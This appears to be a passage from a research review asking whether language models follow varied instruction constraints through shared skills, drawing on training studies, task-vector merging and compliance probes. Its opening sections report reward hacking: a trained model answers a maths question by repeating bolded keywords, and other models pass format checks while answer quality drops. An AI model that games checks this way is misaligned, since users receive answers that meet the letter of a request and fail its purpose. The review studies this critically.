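A model may prioritize the carrier task and so fail a constraint that it could meet. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Many models write a usable recipe but repeat words, whereas models trained on constraint checks tend to obey the constraint but write a worse recipe. Such a change in priority would raise scores on every constraint type the model could already meet, even if the types had no skill in common.

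There is good evidence for such a change. GPT-4.1 rated the trained model's answers below the original's on how well they served the request with its constraints removed. One trained model answered a maths problem about a flower shop by writing the required keywords in bold over and over. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

The team then added a second reward for answers that a separate model rated highly. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score rose only 4.5 points, to 30%, compared with a 19-point gain without it. The two training runs also differed in other settings, such as the number of answers per prompt, so the second reward may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that much of the improvement on unseen constraint types came with worse answers to the request itself.

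In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) dispute the value of training on IFTrain for this reason. In their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, a model must write a document that follows a given outline and meets constraints on individual sections, such as writing one section in German. Many constraints concern a section's content, so an answer that only gets the format right scores close to zero. Training on IFTrain barely improved LIFT-Bench scores, often led to reward hacking (earning the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage), and lowered scores on AdvancedIF, a benchmark with criteria written by experts. Training on their own dataset, LIFT-Train, greatly improved LIFT-Bench scores without lowering AdvancedIF scores.

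The LIFT-Bench comparison favours LIFT-Train because the same program generates the benchmark and the training set. AdvancedIF is independent of both training sets, but the only claim about AdvancedIF is that LIFT-Train does not hurt performance. The two papers are compatible if IFTrain mainly teaches a model to pass checks on format and wording, which make up most of IFBench.

Other results also point to a habit. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) reports that training helped most with format, punctuation and length, and little with constraints that need knowledge, such as writing in a particular language. It interprets this to mean that the training corrects failures to comply and doesn't add new knowledge. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), training Command R7B only on instruction-following prompts also raised its maths scores, by 2.0 to 2.6 points on MATH500 and by about four on AIME 2024, though AIME has only 30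 problems, so four points is little more than one problem. But in Pyatkin's experiments, Tülu's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell slightly from 84.3 to 83.2.

The clearest support comes from *ImpRIF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The team trained models on constraints that take some reasoning to interpret. A simple example would be "Use as many paragraphs as a triangle has sides." The full training raised scores on five outside benchmarks by 7 to 10 points on average, but the team didn't hold out any constraint types, so the gains could reflect either combined skills or overlap between training and test constraints. A smaller, more informative experiment used the same 7,777 prompts throughout and varied only the style of the reasoning and answers that the model learned from, so overlap can't explain the differences in its results. The 32B model scored 46.4% on MultiChallenge,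 a test of long conversations, when trained on the original style, and 54.1% when trained on reasoning that followed each constraint's steps in order and then planned how to meet all of them. The gain on ComplexBench was much smaller, at 1.4 points.

### Evidence for shared skills

*VerIF* (2025) comes closer to testing shared skills. It trained models on five kinds of constraint (length, keywords, format, content and style) and examined each IFEval type separately. Scores rose for most types, including some outside the training set, but they rose more for the types that training covered. A general habit of following constraints could explain the broad gains, and practice on particular types could explain why the covered types gained more. Showing a shared skill would require finding that uncovered types improved more when they were more closely related to the covered ones.

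Pyatkin and colleagues left out one category of IFEval constraints at a time from training. Leaving out length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out letter case or detectable format hardly changed it. Before training, Tülu already scored 94.2% on format and 82.9% on case, against 79.3% on keywords and 68.6% on length, and leaving out a category has little effect if the model is already good at it. The results therefore don't necessarily show that training on the other categories is enough for case and format but not for length and keywords. The reported score also covers all of IFEval, so it doesn't isolate performance on the missing category.

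Shared skills, habits and overlap make different predictions in more targeted experiments.

| Experiment | If types share a skill | If training builds a general habit | If training and test overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one type and test on related and unrelated types | Gains on related types only | Gains wherever the model already had the ability | Gains on types with similar wording or checks |
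| Remove near copies and reword the test constraints | Gains remain | Gains remain | Gains mostly disappear |
| Remind an untrained model to check every constraint | Little of the training gain appears | Much of the training gain appears | Little of the training gain appears |
| Keep the training prompts and change only the reasoning | Small differences | Large differences | Small differences |

Constraints with similar wording usually require similar skills, so the first experiment needs pairs that share only one of the two. For example, "Do not use the word 'fifty'" and "do not use fifty words" have similar wording but require different skills, while "under 30 words" and "short enough for a text message" have different wording but could use the same mechanism for tracking length. A researcher could train a model on one constraint from each pair, test it on the other, and compare the gain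 with the gain on an unrelated constraint such as tone.

### Practice with several constraints at once

Besides looking for skills shared between constraint types, researchers can test whether training on combinations of constraints teaches a model to combine them. Pyatkin and colleagues varied the maximum number of constraints per training prompt from one to six. Training with up to five or six worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. This may reflect a better ability to combine constraints, but a prompt with six constraints also gives the model more individual constraints to practise. To separate these explanations, the comparison would need to match the total number of constraints, not the number of prompts.

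*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) used many more criteria per training prompt, with a median of 19. Qwen3-4B, another small model, gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge, although the training included no conversations. The biggest gain was on retaining instructions over several turns, which rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. The paper suggests that keeping track of many requirements is one skill, whether they arrive together or accumulate during a conversation. Such a skill would be broad, close to a universal mechanism. This remains a hypothesis because there was no control group trained on the same criteria one at a time.

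*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) included a similar control for an image generator, comparing a model trained on simple scenes with one trained on scenes as complex as the test. On complex scenes, simple training achieved 79% of the other model's improvement in partial scores for object counts, but only 55% of its improvement in getting every count right. The paper concludes that complex scenes teach composition, but part of the gap between 79% and 55% is arithmetic. Suppose complex training raises the success rate for each of four independent constraints from 50% to 90%, and simple training achieves 79% of that rise, reaching 81.6%. The chance of meeting all four then rises from 6% to 66% with complex training and to 44% with simple training. Simple training therefore achieves only 64% of complex training's improvement in meeting all four,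 even though neither model learned anything about combining constraints.

### Simple and composite skills during pretraining

Researchers can also test whether complex abilities build on simpler ones by tracking a model through pretraining, when it learns to continue huge amounts of text. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that models acquire skills in a stable order, with simple skills coming before the composite skills that combine them. They defined 53 simple tasks, such as translating a word or changing "run" to "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires forming "running" and then capitalizing it. They tested versions of models saved at intervals during training, with model sizes from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and counted a task as learned when a version first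 passed a fixed accuracy, such as 80%.

The order was similar across models. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It fell to about 0.5 when the threshold was a share of each model's own best accuracy, perhaps because a weak model can reach half of a very low maximum early.

Composite tasks emerged with or after both of their parts in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its parts, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved giving a word's first letter. The test format may explain this, since the example for the simple task asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composites start from a single word.

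The 54 cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Composites that include reversing a word mostly stayed near zero accuracy throughout, and a model can't learn a composite before its parts if it never learns the composite. Models also tend to learn harder tasks later, whether or not those tasks build on easier ones. A better test would compare each composite with its own parts and with unrelated simple tasks of equal difficulty.

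Liu and colleagues also tried to use a model's internal representations to predict when it would learn a composite task. For each task, they computed a function vector by averaging the activations at the end of prompts that the model answered correctly. They then predicted the task's learning curve from the curves of other tasks, weighting tasks with similar vectors more heavily. The predictions correlated well with the real curves, with an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. Most curves rise during training, so a fair baseline would be the unweighted average of the other tasks' curves.

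The exception matters most for composition. When the prediction used only simple tasks, the average error rose from about 0.10 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. R² changed much less, and even rose slightly for the largest model, because it measures whether the curve has the right shape, not the right level. Liu and colleagues infer that composite tasks share something that their simple parts don't capture. This could be an ability to chain operations, in which case knowing the parts would not be enough to follow two constraints together.

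### Adding the weight changes of two skills

If two skills are separate, it might be possible to train them separately and add the resulting changes to the model's weights (its learned parameters). The change in weights from fine-tuning on a task is called a task vector. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) added pairs of task vectors to one base model and measured how far the result departed from simple addition. Unlike adding a steering vector, adding a task vector changes the model permanently.

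Their measure uses logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. If ℓ₀ is the base model's logits and ℓ_a and ℓ_b are the logits after adding each task vector alone, the additive prediction is

ℓ_a + ℓ_b − ℓ₀.

Suppose the base model gives a token a logit of 1, the coding vector alone raises it to 3, and the safety vector alone lowers it to 0. If the two effects add, the combined model's logit should be 3 + 0 − 1 = 2, and any other value indicates an interaction. Zhu and colleagues convert logits to probabilities, measure the combined model's distance from this prediction, and divide it by the combined model's distance from the base model. They repeat this for different strengths of the two vectors.

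On ordinary coding prompts, the resulting ratio was 6.9 percentage points higher for coding plus safety than for coding plus maths. The difference fell to 0.3 points when the team put the same prompts into the instruction template used in fine-tuning. It was 12.5 points in a chat template that fine-tuning had not used, contrary to the team's prediction. These figures are differences in the ratio, not in accuracy, and tests of whether the generated code worked found no clear difference between the pairs.

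The interaction may also have persisted despite the ratio's fall to 0.3. A companion study by Zhu found that prompts in the style of the training template strengthen each vector's own effect, which increases the ratio's denominator by a factor of 11 to 35 and makes the same interaction look small by comparison. Testing a merged model only in its training format could therefore make two skills for satisfying constraints look more independent than they are.

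Two vectors can also interact because they improve the same ability. The second then has less left to improve, so the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. On coding prompts, Zhu and colleagues found ratios of about 0.4% for a coding vector plus a random one, 2.5% for coding plus maths, 8.5% for coding plus safety, and 9.3% for two separate training runs on the same task. They say the ratio rises with relatedness, but it is not obvious why coding should be closer to safety than to maths. Combining two runs on the same task also moves the model twice as far in nearly one direction, which could produce non-additivity by itself.

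Zhu and colleagues combined broad tasks rather than constraint types. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) merges instruction-following ability into a reasoning model and reports gains on IFBench and two other unseen benchmarks, but it also merges the ability as a whole. A more direct test would be to fine-tune separate copies of one model on word limits, sentence limits and formal tone. If the two limits share a skill, their vectors should interact more strongly with each other than either does with the vector for tone.

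## Probes that predict whether a constraint is met

Researchers can also look for shared skills without changing the model by testing whether a probe trained on some constraint types transfers to others. Heo and colleagues ran one large experiment of this kind, and Rocchetti and Ferrara ran another.

### The instruction-following dimension

Heo and colleagues (ICLR 2025) added each of five types of constraint to the same 100 tasks. The constraints were to include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a keyword a given number of times, leave placeholders such as "[name]", and finish with a given sentence. The tasks had to be the same for every type because if one type came mostly with poems and another mostly with emails, a probe that only detected emails could seem to detect a constraint. The four models (two Llama 2 chat models, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 mini) are small and now old.

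The team scored its probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If each answer that met its constraint is paired with each answer that didn't, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the probe gave the successful answer the higher score. For example, if three successes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two failures score 0.5 and 0.2, the success scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When a model nearly always complies, a probe that always predicts "complied" would have high accuracy but not a high AUROC.

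On carrier tasks that the probe had not seen in training, AUROC at the first token was between 0.74 and 0.88. (The section "What the probes are reading, and when" discusses how a probe can predict success so early.) On constraint types that it had not seen, AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56. Using 25 constraint types instead of five did not fix this.

Heo and colleagues call the direction that their probe found the "instruction-following dimension". Despite its name, the direction is specific to the five kinds of instruction that the probe was trained on. It did little better than guessing on other kinds, where a universal signal would also have to work. Rocchetti and Ferrara nevertheless cite the study in their introduction for a general signal. Heo and colleagues also steered models along this direction, which the section on steering vectors covers.

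Even the good result on new carrier tasks may partly reflect differences in difficulty between constraint types. If the probe was trained on all five types together, as the search for a single dimension suggests, it could do well just by detecting which type the prompt contains. Suppose a model meets one constraint type 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, and a probe gives every prompt of the first type the same high score and every prompt of the second the same low score. Its AUROC would be 0.81, counting ties as half. That is typical of the scores in this study, but the probe's scores wouldn't distinguish successful answers from failed ones within either type.

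*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) shows how much of a probe's score can come from differences in how often each constraint is met. Its probes predicted which ingredients a model would leave out of a dish. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient was right 77.4% of the time. Probes beat this baseline only for soy sauce and sugar. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) deals with the same problem in AI agents by computing AUROC within each task, so that a probe can't raise its score just by separating hard tasks from easy ones. The equivalent for constraints would be to compute AUROC within each constraint type. The paper also compares its probes with a baseline that uses only the length of the run so far.

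The shortcut would also make the failure on new types less informative. A probe that has only learned which of four constraint types are easy or hard has learned nothing useful about a fifth, so it might fail even if the model had a universal signal. Researchers could remove the shortcut by training on equal numbers of successes and failures for each type.

### Transfer in reverse

Three of the five types concern keywords, so whenever Heo and colleagues left out one of them, two related types stayed in the training set. The hypothesis of shared intermediate skills predicts at least some transfer from those two to the one left out. If the scores on new types are averages over all five held-out types, an average of 0.56 means the three keyword types could have scored about 0.60 each if the other two scored 0.50. This result gives little support to either shared skills or a universal mechanism.

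However, some constraint types might transfer in reverse. Suppose a direction in the model indicates how likely the answer is to contain a keyword. A high value would predict success when the prompt requires the word and failure when the prompt forbids it. A probe trained on required words would then rank answers about forbidden words in the wrong order, and its AUROC would be close to zero even though both types depend on the same direction.

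*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a case of this on a different problem. The correct answer depended on which of two slots in the prompt was larger and on a rule that the researchers could flip. They trained a probe with the rule in one orientation and tested it with the rule flipped. At layers 16 and 20, its AUROC was 0.000. Since chance is 0.5, this score means that the probe had picked up the relevant information but ranked the cases in exactly the wrong order.

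An average near 0.5 can therefore hide strong transfer in both directions, so we'd want to see the score for each pair of types. Small effects are also hard to detect with this much data. If a type has 100 answers and half are successes, chance alone typically moves the AUROC by about 0.06.

### One probe for nine constraint types

Rocchetti and Ferrara chose a more varied set of constraints and tested pairs of types. Three of their nine types are structural: an exact number of words (from 2 to 21), an exact number of characters (from 30 to 280), and valid JSON. Two are lexical, where one requires a given term and the other forbids it. The other four concern the text's topic, sentiment, register and toxicity. They probed a Gemma 2 model, Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen 2.5 model, ranging from half a billion to eight billion parameters.

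For each type of constraint, they combined five prompt templates with the possible values. The answers came from four language models and existing collections of text. Half of the examples met the constraint, and the other half were answers that suited a different request of the same type, such as a good 20-word sentence after a request for five words. They used 70% of the examples to train the probes, 15% to choose settings and 15% to test.

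They then trained specialist and general probes. If a single signal tracked compliance with every type, pooling the types should not hurt performance, because the general probe would learn the same direction as the specialists from many more examples.

| Model | Mean accuracy of the nine specialists | Accuracy of the general probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Llama | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
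| Qwen | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

The general probe does worse in all three models, and Rocchetti and Ferrara infer that constraint types share little of their representation. The result does count against the simplest version of the universal mechanism. But chance is 0.50, so the general probe keeps most of the specialists' advantage over chance in every model, and its accuracy matches or beats that of some individual specialists. (This last comparison is a little unfair to those specialists, since they may have the hardest constraint types. The fair comparison is with the general probe's accuracy on the same type.)

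A linear probe trained on pooled data from all nine types can succeed even if the types share nothing. Each type might have its own direction, at right angles to the others, with compliance moving the activation one way along it and violation moving it the other way. The probe can then use the sum of the nine directions, which picks up the right signal for every type. However, it also picks up the irrelevant variation, or noise, along the other eight directions. If every direction is equally noisy and the noise is independent, the total noise is √9 = 3 times as large as for a probe trained on one type.

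With normally distributed noise, a specialist accuracy of 0.76 then corresponds to a general accuracy of 0.59, but Llama's general probe reached 0.72. The predictions for Gemma and Qwen are 0.59 and 0.57, also below the measured 0.68 and 0.63. In this toy model, we would expect the measured accuracies with between one and three separate directions, not nine. This favours some sharing, and is arguably better evidence against atomic representations than anything Rocchetti and Ferrara say about the table.

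I wouldn't rely heavily on the exact numbers, though, because they depend on the assumption about noise. If activations hardly vary along the direction for word limits when the prompt is about toxicity, adding that direction to the general probe doesn't lower its accuracy, and the general probe could equal the specialists without any sharing. The accuracies are also averages over specialists of different quality, whereas the calculation treats all nine as equally good.

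The published accuracies also average over layers and token positions, which hides differences between them. A specialist that is right 95% of the time at half of these places and 50% at the rest averages 72.5%, the same as one that is right 72.5% of the time everywhere, but only the first shows that the model clearly represents compliance somewhere. Llama's four-point gap could likewise mean that the general probe is slightly worse everywhere, or that it matches the specialists in some layers and falls far behind in others. A universal signal that existed only in the last third of the network would fit the second pattern, but the average would make it look like weak sharing throughout.

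The gap is smallest in Llama, the largest of the three models. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that larger models organise their separate skills better, and they reject the idea that larger models develop a more unified signal. The three models come from different companies and differ in much besides size, so the data aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

### Early and late layers

Rocchetti and Ferrara also found that probes can first detect compliance with structural constraints in early layers and with semantic constraints in late layers. They count this as further evidence against a universal mechanism, since one mechanism should presumably operate in one place.

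A universal mechanism for checking compliance could also produce the pattern in the data, where only structural constraints are readable in early layers. The model has to identify an email's register before it can check whether the email is formal, and that may take more layers than detecting an opening brace in JSON. A universal signal could combine these results once they were available. If so, the general probe should match the specialized probes in the late layers, where all the results are present, and a probe for word limits should begin to work on tone. Accuracy averaged over all layers can't show whether this happens.

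The order in which constraints become readable also doesn't distinguish the other two hypotheses. If word limits and character limits both become readable in an early layer, the model may use one running measure of length for both, or it may compute two different lengths at about the same depth.

Probes on early layers may also detect wording instead of meaning. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tested five phrasings of the same instruction, four of which shared a cue. At layer 8, probes transferred among those four with an average AUROC of 0.948, but scored 0.497 on the phrasing without the cue. The signal transferred properly to new phrasings only at layers 24 and 32. Constraint types with similar vocabulary could show the same false transfer. For example, Rocchetti and Ferrara used the same 16 terms, including "dog", "game" and "company", for both required and forbidden words, so an early-layer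 probe that transferred between the two constraint types might only be detecting the terms.

### Which constraint types go together

The main evidence for intermediate skills is a matrix of transfer scores. Rocchetti and Ferrara tested each specialist probe on the other eight constraint types, which gives 72 scores per model. They report that transfer is weak overall and that the exceptions are mostly between types that require similar skills. The clearest exception is Llama's topic probe, which scores between 0.78 and 0.87 on sentiment and term exclusion.

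Topic and sentiment make a reasonable pair because both depend on what a whole text means. The skill that connects topic with term exclusion is less clear. Writing about business instead of sport requires the model to keep to a subject, whereas avoiding the word "dog" requires it to leave out one word, whatever the subject. Both involve controlling the content of the answer, but so does nearly every constraint, and a skill that broad would be close to the universal mechanism that the study rejects.

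A probe that detected whether the text matches the words in the prompt wouldn't explain the score either. Trained on topic and tested on term exclusion, it would score well below 0.5, because a match means success when the prompt asks for an article about business but failure when the prompt says not to use the word "company". The score of about 0.8 suggests that the topic probe picked up something closer to compliance itself, or else some feature of how the examples were built. If it is compliance, the study's strongest transfer result is evidence for a more general signal than its conclusion allows.

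A second analysis groups the constraint types differently, by how similar their probe directions are. For each type, the researchers took the directions used by a series of linear probes and projected the same pool of activations onto them. They then measured how closely the projections for each pair of types varied together, on a scale from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones.

| Model | Groups of constraint types |
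|---|---|
| Gemma | Term inclusion, term exclusion, topic, toxicity / character count, word count, JSON, register, sentiment |
| Llama | Character count / register, JSON, term inclusion, topic / toxicity, term exclusion, sentiment, word count |
| Qwen | Term exclusion, toxicity / register, topic / term inclusion, sentiment / character count, word count, JSON |

In Llama, the topic probe transferred well to sentiment and term exclusion, but topic falls in a different group from both. The two results differ on which types are related. They are compatible because the transfer test uses one probe and the grouping uses several directions for each type, but we can't use one to confirm the other.

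The groups also change from model to model. Rocchetti and Ferrara say that term exclusion is repeatedly grouped with toxicity, and the structural types with each other. The three structural types are together in Gemma and Qwen, but in Llama each is in a different group. Character count and word count, the pair that most obviously ought to share a skill, are in different groups in the largest model.

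Only term exclusion and toxicity are together in all three models. It is a plausible pair, as both ask the model to leave something out. But how many pairs would agree by luck? There are 36 possible pairs. Gemma's groups put 16 of them together, Llama's put 12 together and Qwen's put six together. Three unrelated groupings of these sizes would agree on an average of

36 × (16/36) × (12/36) × (6/36) ≈ 0.9 pairs.

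The data contain one recurring pair, which is about what we would expect if the models had nothing in common. This is a rough check, because flat groups like these lose some detail about how close the types are.

Rocchetti and Ferrara instead propose that the kinds of skill are the same across models but that each model combines them in its own way. This could be true, but then no grouping could be evidence against shared skills. They also acknowledge that the activations for each type come from whichever layer suits it best, and that directions in different layers may not line up, which adds noise to the comparison.

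A fairer test would choose the related pairs in advance, such as word count with character count and term inclusion with term exclusion, and compare them with an unrelated pair such as word count and sentiment. Most of the 72 scores are for unrelated types, where weak transfer is expected whether representations are atomic or skills are shared, so only the few related pairs can help distinguish between the two explanations.

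### Shared skills that a compliance probe would miss

Low transfer between related constraint types wouldn't prove that the model uses a separate skill for each, because complying with a constraint is different from using a skill. Suppose a model keeps one running count of length and compares it with whatever limit the prompt sets. A 40-word answer meets a limit of "under 50 words" but not "under 30 words", so compliance depends on the limit as well as the count. The model may store the result of this comparison along different directions for word limits and character limits. A probe trained on the result for word limits would then fail on character limits, even though the model used the same count for both.

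A better test would look for the count directly. *LARFT* (2026), a study of training models to obey length instructions, describes a suitable method. It fits a linear function to a model's activations to predict the length of the answer, then measures the correlation between predicted and actual length. Researchers could fit such a function on prompts with word limits and test it on prompts with character or sentence limits. They would have to account for the fact that longer answers have more words, characters and sentences, so a record of position in the text would predict all three. Prompts with no length limit would be a useful control. If the function worked equally well on them, it would be reading something the model tracks anyway, rather than a skill it uses specifically for length constraints.

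Accuracy, which Rocchetti and Ferrara report for their probes, can also hide a direction that constraint types share. Suppose a probe ranks the answers for a new constraint type perfectly but scores them all above the cut-off set in training. It will predict "complied" for every answer, so its accuracy on balanced data will be 50%, even though its AUROC is 1. Heo and colleagues' results don't have this problem, and they still show almost no transfer to new types.

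Linear probes have a deeper limitation. Let a be +1 if the instruction is to write formally and −1 if it is to write informally, and let b be +1 if the answer is formal and −1 if it is informal. The answer complies when a = b.

| Request (a) | Text (b) | Complies? | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −2 |
| +1 | −1 | no | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | no | 0 |

The sum a + b doesn't rank the successes above the failures, since one success has the highest value and the other has the lowest. With equal numbers of all four cases, every weighted sum of a and b has an AUROC of 0.5. The product a × b gives the right answer every time, but a linear probe can't multiply a by b. The probe could therefore perform no better than chance even if the activation contained both facts and a later layer could easily combine them.

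In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the correct answer depended on two facts in this way when the training data included both orientations of the rule. Probes at layers 8 and 16 performed at chance, even when trained from scratch on the test prompts. At layer 28, a probe transferred to new prompt templates with an AUROC of 0.984, so the model had evidently combined the facts by then and stored the result in linear form. This transfer is among the strongest in recent work on probes, but it is across templates rather than constraint types.

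A linear probe could miss a universal signal of compliance if the researchers looked in the wrong layer or if the model doesn't represent the signal linearly. Small neural networks used as probes would detect products like a × b, but their greater capacity makes control tasks with random labels more important.

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, give another reason to distrust conclusions drawn from separate directions. They studied how OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters represent simple instructions, such as giving the antonym of an adjective or saying whether an animal can fly. These instructions are carrier tasks rather than constraints on an answer. A linear probe identified the instruction from the activation at its last token with more than 98% accuracy, even across 200 rephrasings of each paired instruction, so by this measure every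 instruction has its own representation.

To test what the representations do, the team then ran the model with a filler token in place of the instruction and pasted in the activation recorded at the end of the real instruction. Pasting it into two layers at once often helped the correct answer by more than the two separate effects added together. For the question of whether an animal can fly, pasting into layers 3 and 7 together worked much better than pasting into either alone.

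Some of this excess may come from how the team measured it. For each instruction, they tested the ten pairs of layers with the largest combined effect, which could inflate the excess. Their main score is also the reciprocal of the correct answer's rank among possible next tokens, so moving from tenth to first place raises it ten times as much as moving from hundredth to tenth. This alone could make two equal pushes appear to have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. However, the team saw the same pattern in the logits, which don't depend on rank.

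Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that an instruction's representation selects which later pathway the model uses. If constraints work similarly, probes are less able to distinguish atomic representations from shared skills. A linear probe could perfectly separate the representations of "under 50 words" and "under 300 characters" even if both activated the same later machinery for length, so finding atomic representations would not rule out a shared skill.

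Probes that predict success of any kind often transfer poorly. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) describes trained detectors of false answers as accurate but limited in how well they generalise. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) reports several directions that predict whether an answer is correct, many of them nearly at right angles to each other and each suited to different data and tasks. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, searched for internal features that respond to ungrammatical sentences and found none that all categories of error consistently shared.

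These results may mean that language models have no general internal signal for whether they are getting something right, in which case instruction following is one more example. Or probes trained on a narrow set of examples may tend to learn features specific to those examples, whether or not a general signal also exists. The second possibility is a reason to train on many constraint types before testing on a new one. Heo and colleagues' result with 25 types is therefore the most relevant here, and it went against the universal mechanism. It is better evidence than the low scores in Rocchetti and Ferrara's matrix, where each probe was trained on a single type.

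Even a probe that transferred to every constraint type would not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied questions in which an obvious answer conflicts with an unstated practical requirement. Probes detected the requirement with more than 88% accuracy in two open models. The researchers then tried to repair the wrong answers by replacing activations with ones from a different prompt. This moved one model by 6.4 nats, a unit of log-probability, and corrected the failure, but it had almost no effect on the other model (−0.07 nats). Probe accuracy did not reveal this difference between the models.

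## What the probes are reading, and when

The two large probe studies disagree about when a model's activations first carry information about compliance. Heo and colleagues predicted success from the first token, before the model had generated any of the answer. Rocchetti and Ferrara probed the special tokens that separate the prompt from the answer, and their accuracy was about 0.5, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose sharply once the answer began, stayed between 0.85 and 0.95 until the end, and peaked at the token that closes the answer. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that a model monitors compliance during generation and does not plan for it beforehand, and they suggest that the peak may be a final check.

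But the studies used different answers and different labels, and that alone could produce both results in a single model.

### Two ways of labelling answers

Heo and colleagues had each model write its own answers and labelled each answer by whether it met the constraint. Each label therefore records whether that model went on to meet the constraint after that prompt, and the activation at the end of the prompt may contain information about that outcome.

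Rocchetti and Ferrara placed each of a fixed set of texts after a prompt and ran a small Qwen model over the whole sequence in a single pass, as if the text were the model's answer. For topic, sentiment, register and toxicity, every text came from an existing dataset, such as news stories or film reviews. For the other constraint types, four language models wrote texts, and more came from a web corpus for every type except JSON. The probed model was not one of those four, so it processed only text written by other models or by people.

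Most violations were borrowed from other requests of the same type, so the same text could appear under both labels. Suppose there are only two texts and two prompts, one asking for five words and the other for 20.

| Prompt | Text placed after it | Activation before the text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5 words" | 5-word sentence | a | complied |
| "5 words" | 20-word sentence | a | violated |
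| "20 words" | 5-word sentence | b | violated |
| "20 words" | 20-word sentence | b | complied |

Attention is causal, so the activation before the text depends only on the prompt. The first two rows have the same activation, so any probe must make the same prediction for both and get exactly one right. The same is true of the last two rows, so the probe scores exactly 0.5 whatever the model does. Even if the model had planned a complete five-word sentence, the label would still depend on a text that someone else chose.

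Rocchetti and Ferrara don't discuss this consequence, which is an inference from the method they describe. The inference holds only if each prompt has equal numbers of complying and violating texts. Their appendix gives a 50/50 balance but doesn't specify whether it holds for each prompt or only for each constraint type. If 60% of the texts after "5 words" complied and 40% of those after "20 words" did, a probe could score 0.6 from the request alone. A measured accuracy near 0.5 therefore suggests that the balance held at least roughly for each prompt. It is not evidence against planning, because the result would be the same whether or not the model plans.

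One complication in the appendix is that swapping answers between requests wouldn't produce violations for two constraint types. A sentence that correctly avoids "cat" will usually avoid "dog" as well. A valid JSON object about a vehicle still passes when the prompt asks for an animal, because the checking program only tests whether the text is valid JSON. The paper's example of a JSON failure is malformed text. The violations of these types probably came from somewhere else. Their source doesn't matter before the text begins, as long as each prompt is balanced, but it affects what the probes could be reading afterwards.

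### Predicting the model's own answers

Two other studies labelled a model's own answers, and both found information about the answer in activations at the end of the prompt. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for exactly three bullet points or for JSON with given fields. They trained a linear probe on the last token of the prompt and used its predictions only when its confidence was high. On JSON, at least 84% of these predictions were correct, but the probe made them for only a small share of prompts (over 8%) in two of the three datasets and for none in the third. To judge this accuracy, we would also need to know how often the model produced valid JSON, since always predicting success could be 84% correct too.

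Rocchetti and Ferrara tested a version of the same model, with JSON among their constraints, and found almost no signal before the text began. Their labels guarantee that result, so the two findings don't conflict.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, used small neural networks as probes on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. From the prompt alone, the probes predicted the length of the answer, the number of reasoning steps in a maths solution and which animal would appear in a story, all better than chance. The probes also worked on prompts from a different dataset. Two of them, which predicted the animal and whether the answer to a medical question would be correct, did well at the start of the answer, worse in the middle and better again towards the end. Heo and colleagues saw a similar dip. The accuracy of Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes doesn't dip,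 which may be because they detect a mismatch with the request, while the others forecast what the model will do.

However, a successful forecast doesn't show that the model has a plan. Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, so the prompt determines every property of the answer. Some of these properties are easy to guess. A person could predict, without seeing any activations, that a request for a detailed essay will get a longer answer than "What is the capital of France?" Predicting the animal in a story is better evidence of a plan because the prompt doesn't name it, although the opening of the story may give hints.

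Success on a constraint can be just as easy to guess. A model asked for a cake recipe without the word "meeting" will almost certainly comply, because cake recipes don't mention meetings. The recipe probes in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* have the same problem. A Scandinavian salmon dish contains no soy sauce whether or not the model has learned to avoid it, so the best probe may have been detecting the cuisine. That would explain why it beat the base rates only for soy sauce and sugar, whose relevance varies most between dishes. When asked directly which ingredients it would use, the model was right 87.8% of the time, four percentage points more than the best probe.

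A fairer test would include only prompts where the model would break the constraint if it weren't stated. For a forbidden word, researchers could first run the request without the ban and keep the cases where the model used the word.

### Phrasing and difficulty

Heo and colleagues found that their direction is more closely related to how a prompt is phrased than to how difficult the carrier task or the constraint is. So the probe probably isn't detecting an internal estimate that the constraint will be hard to meet.

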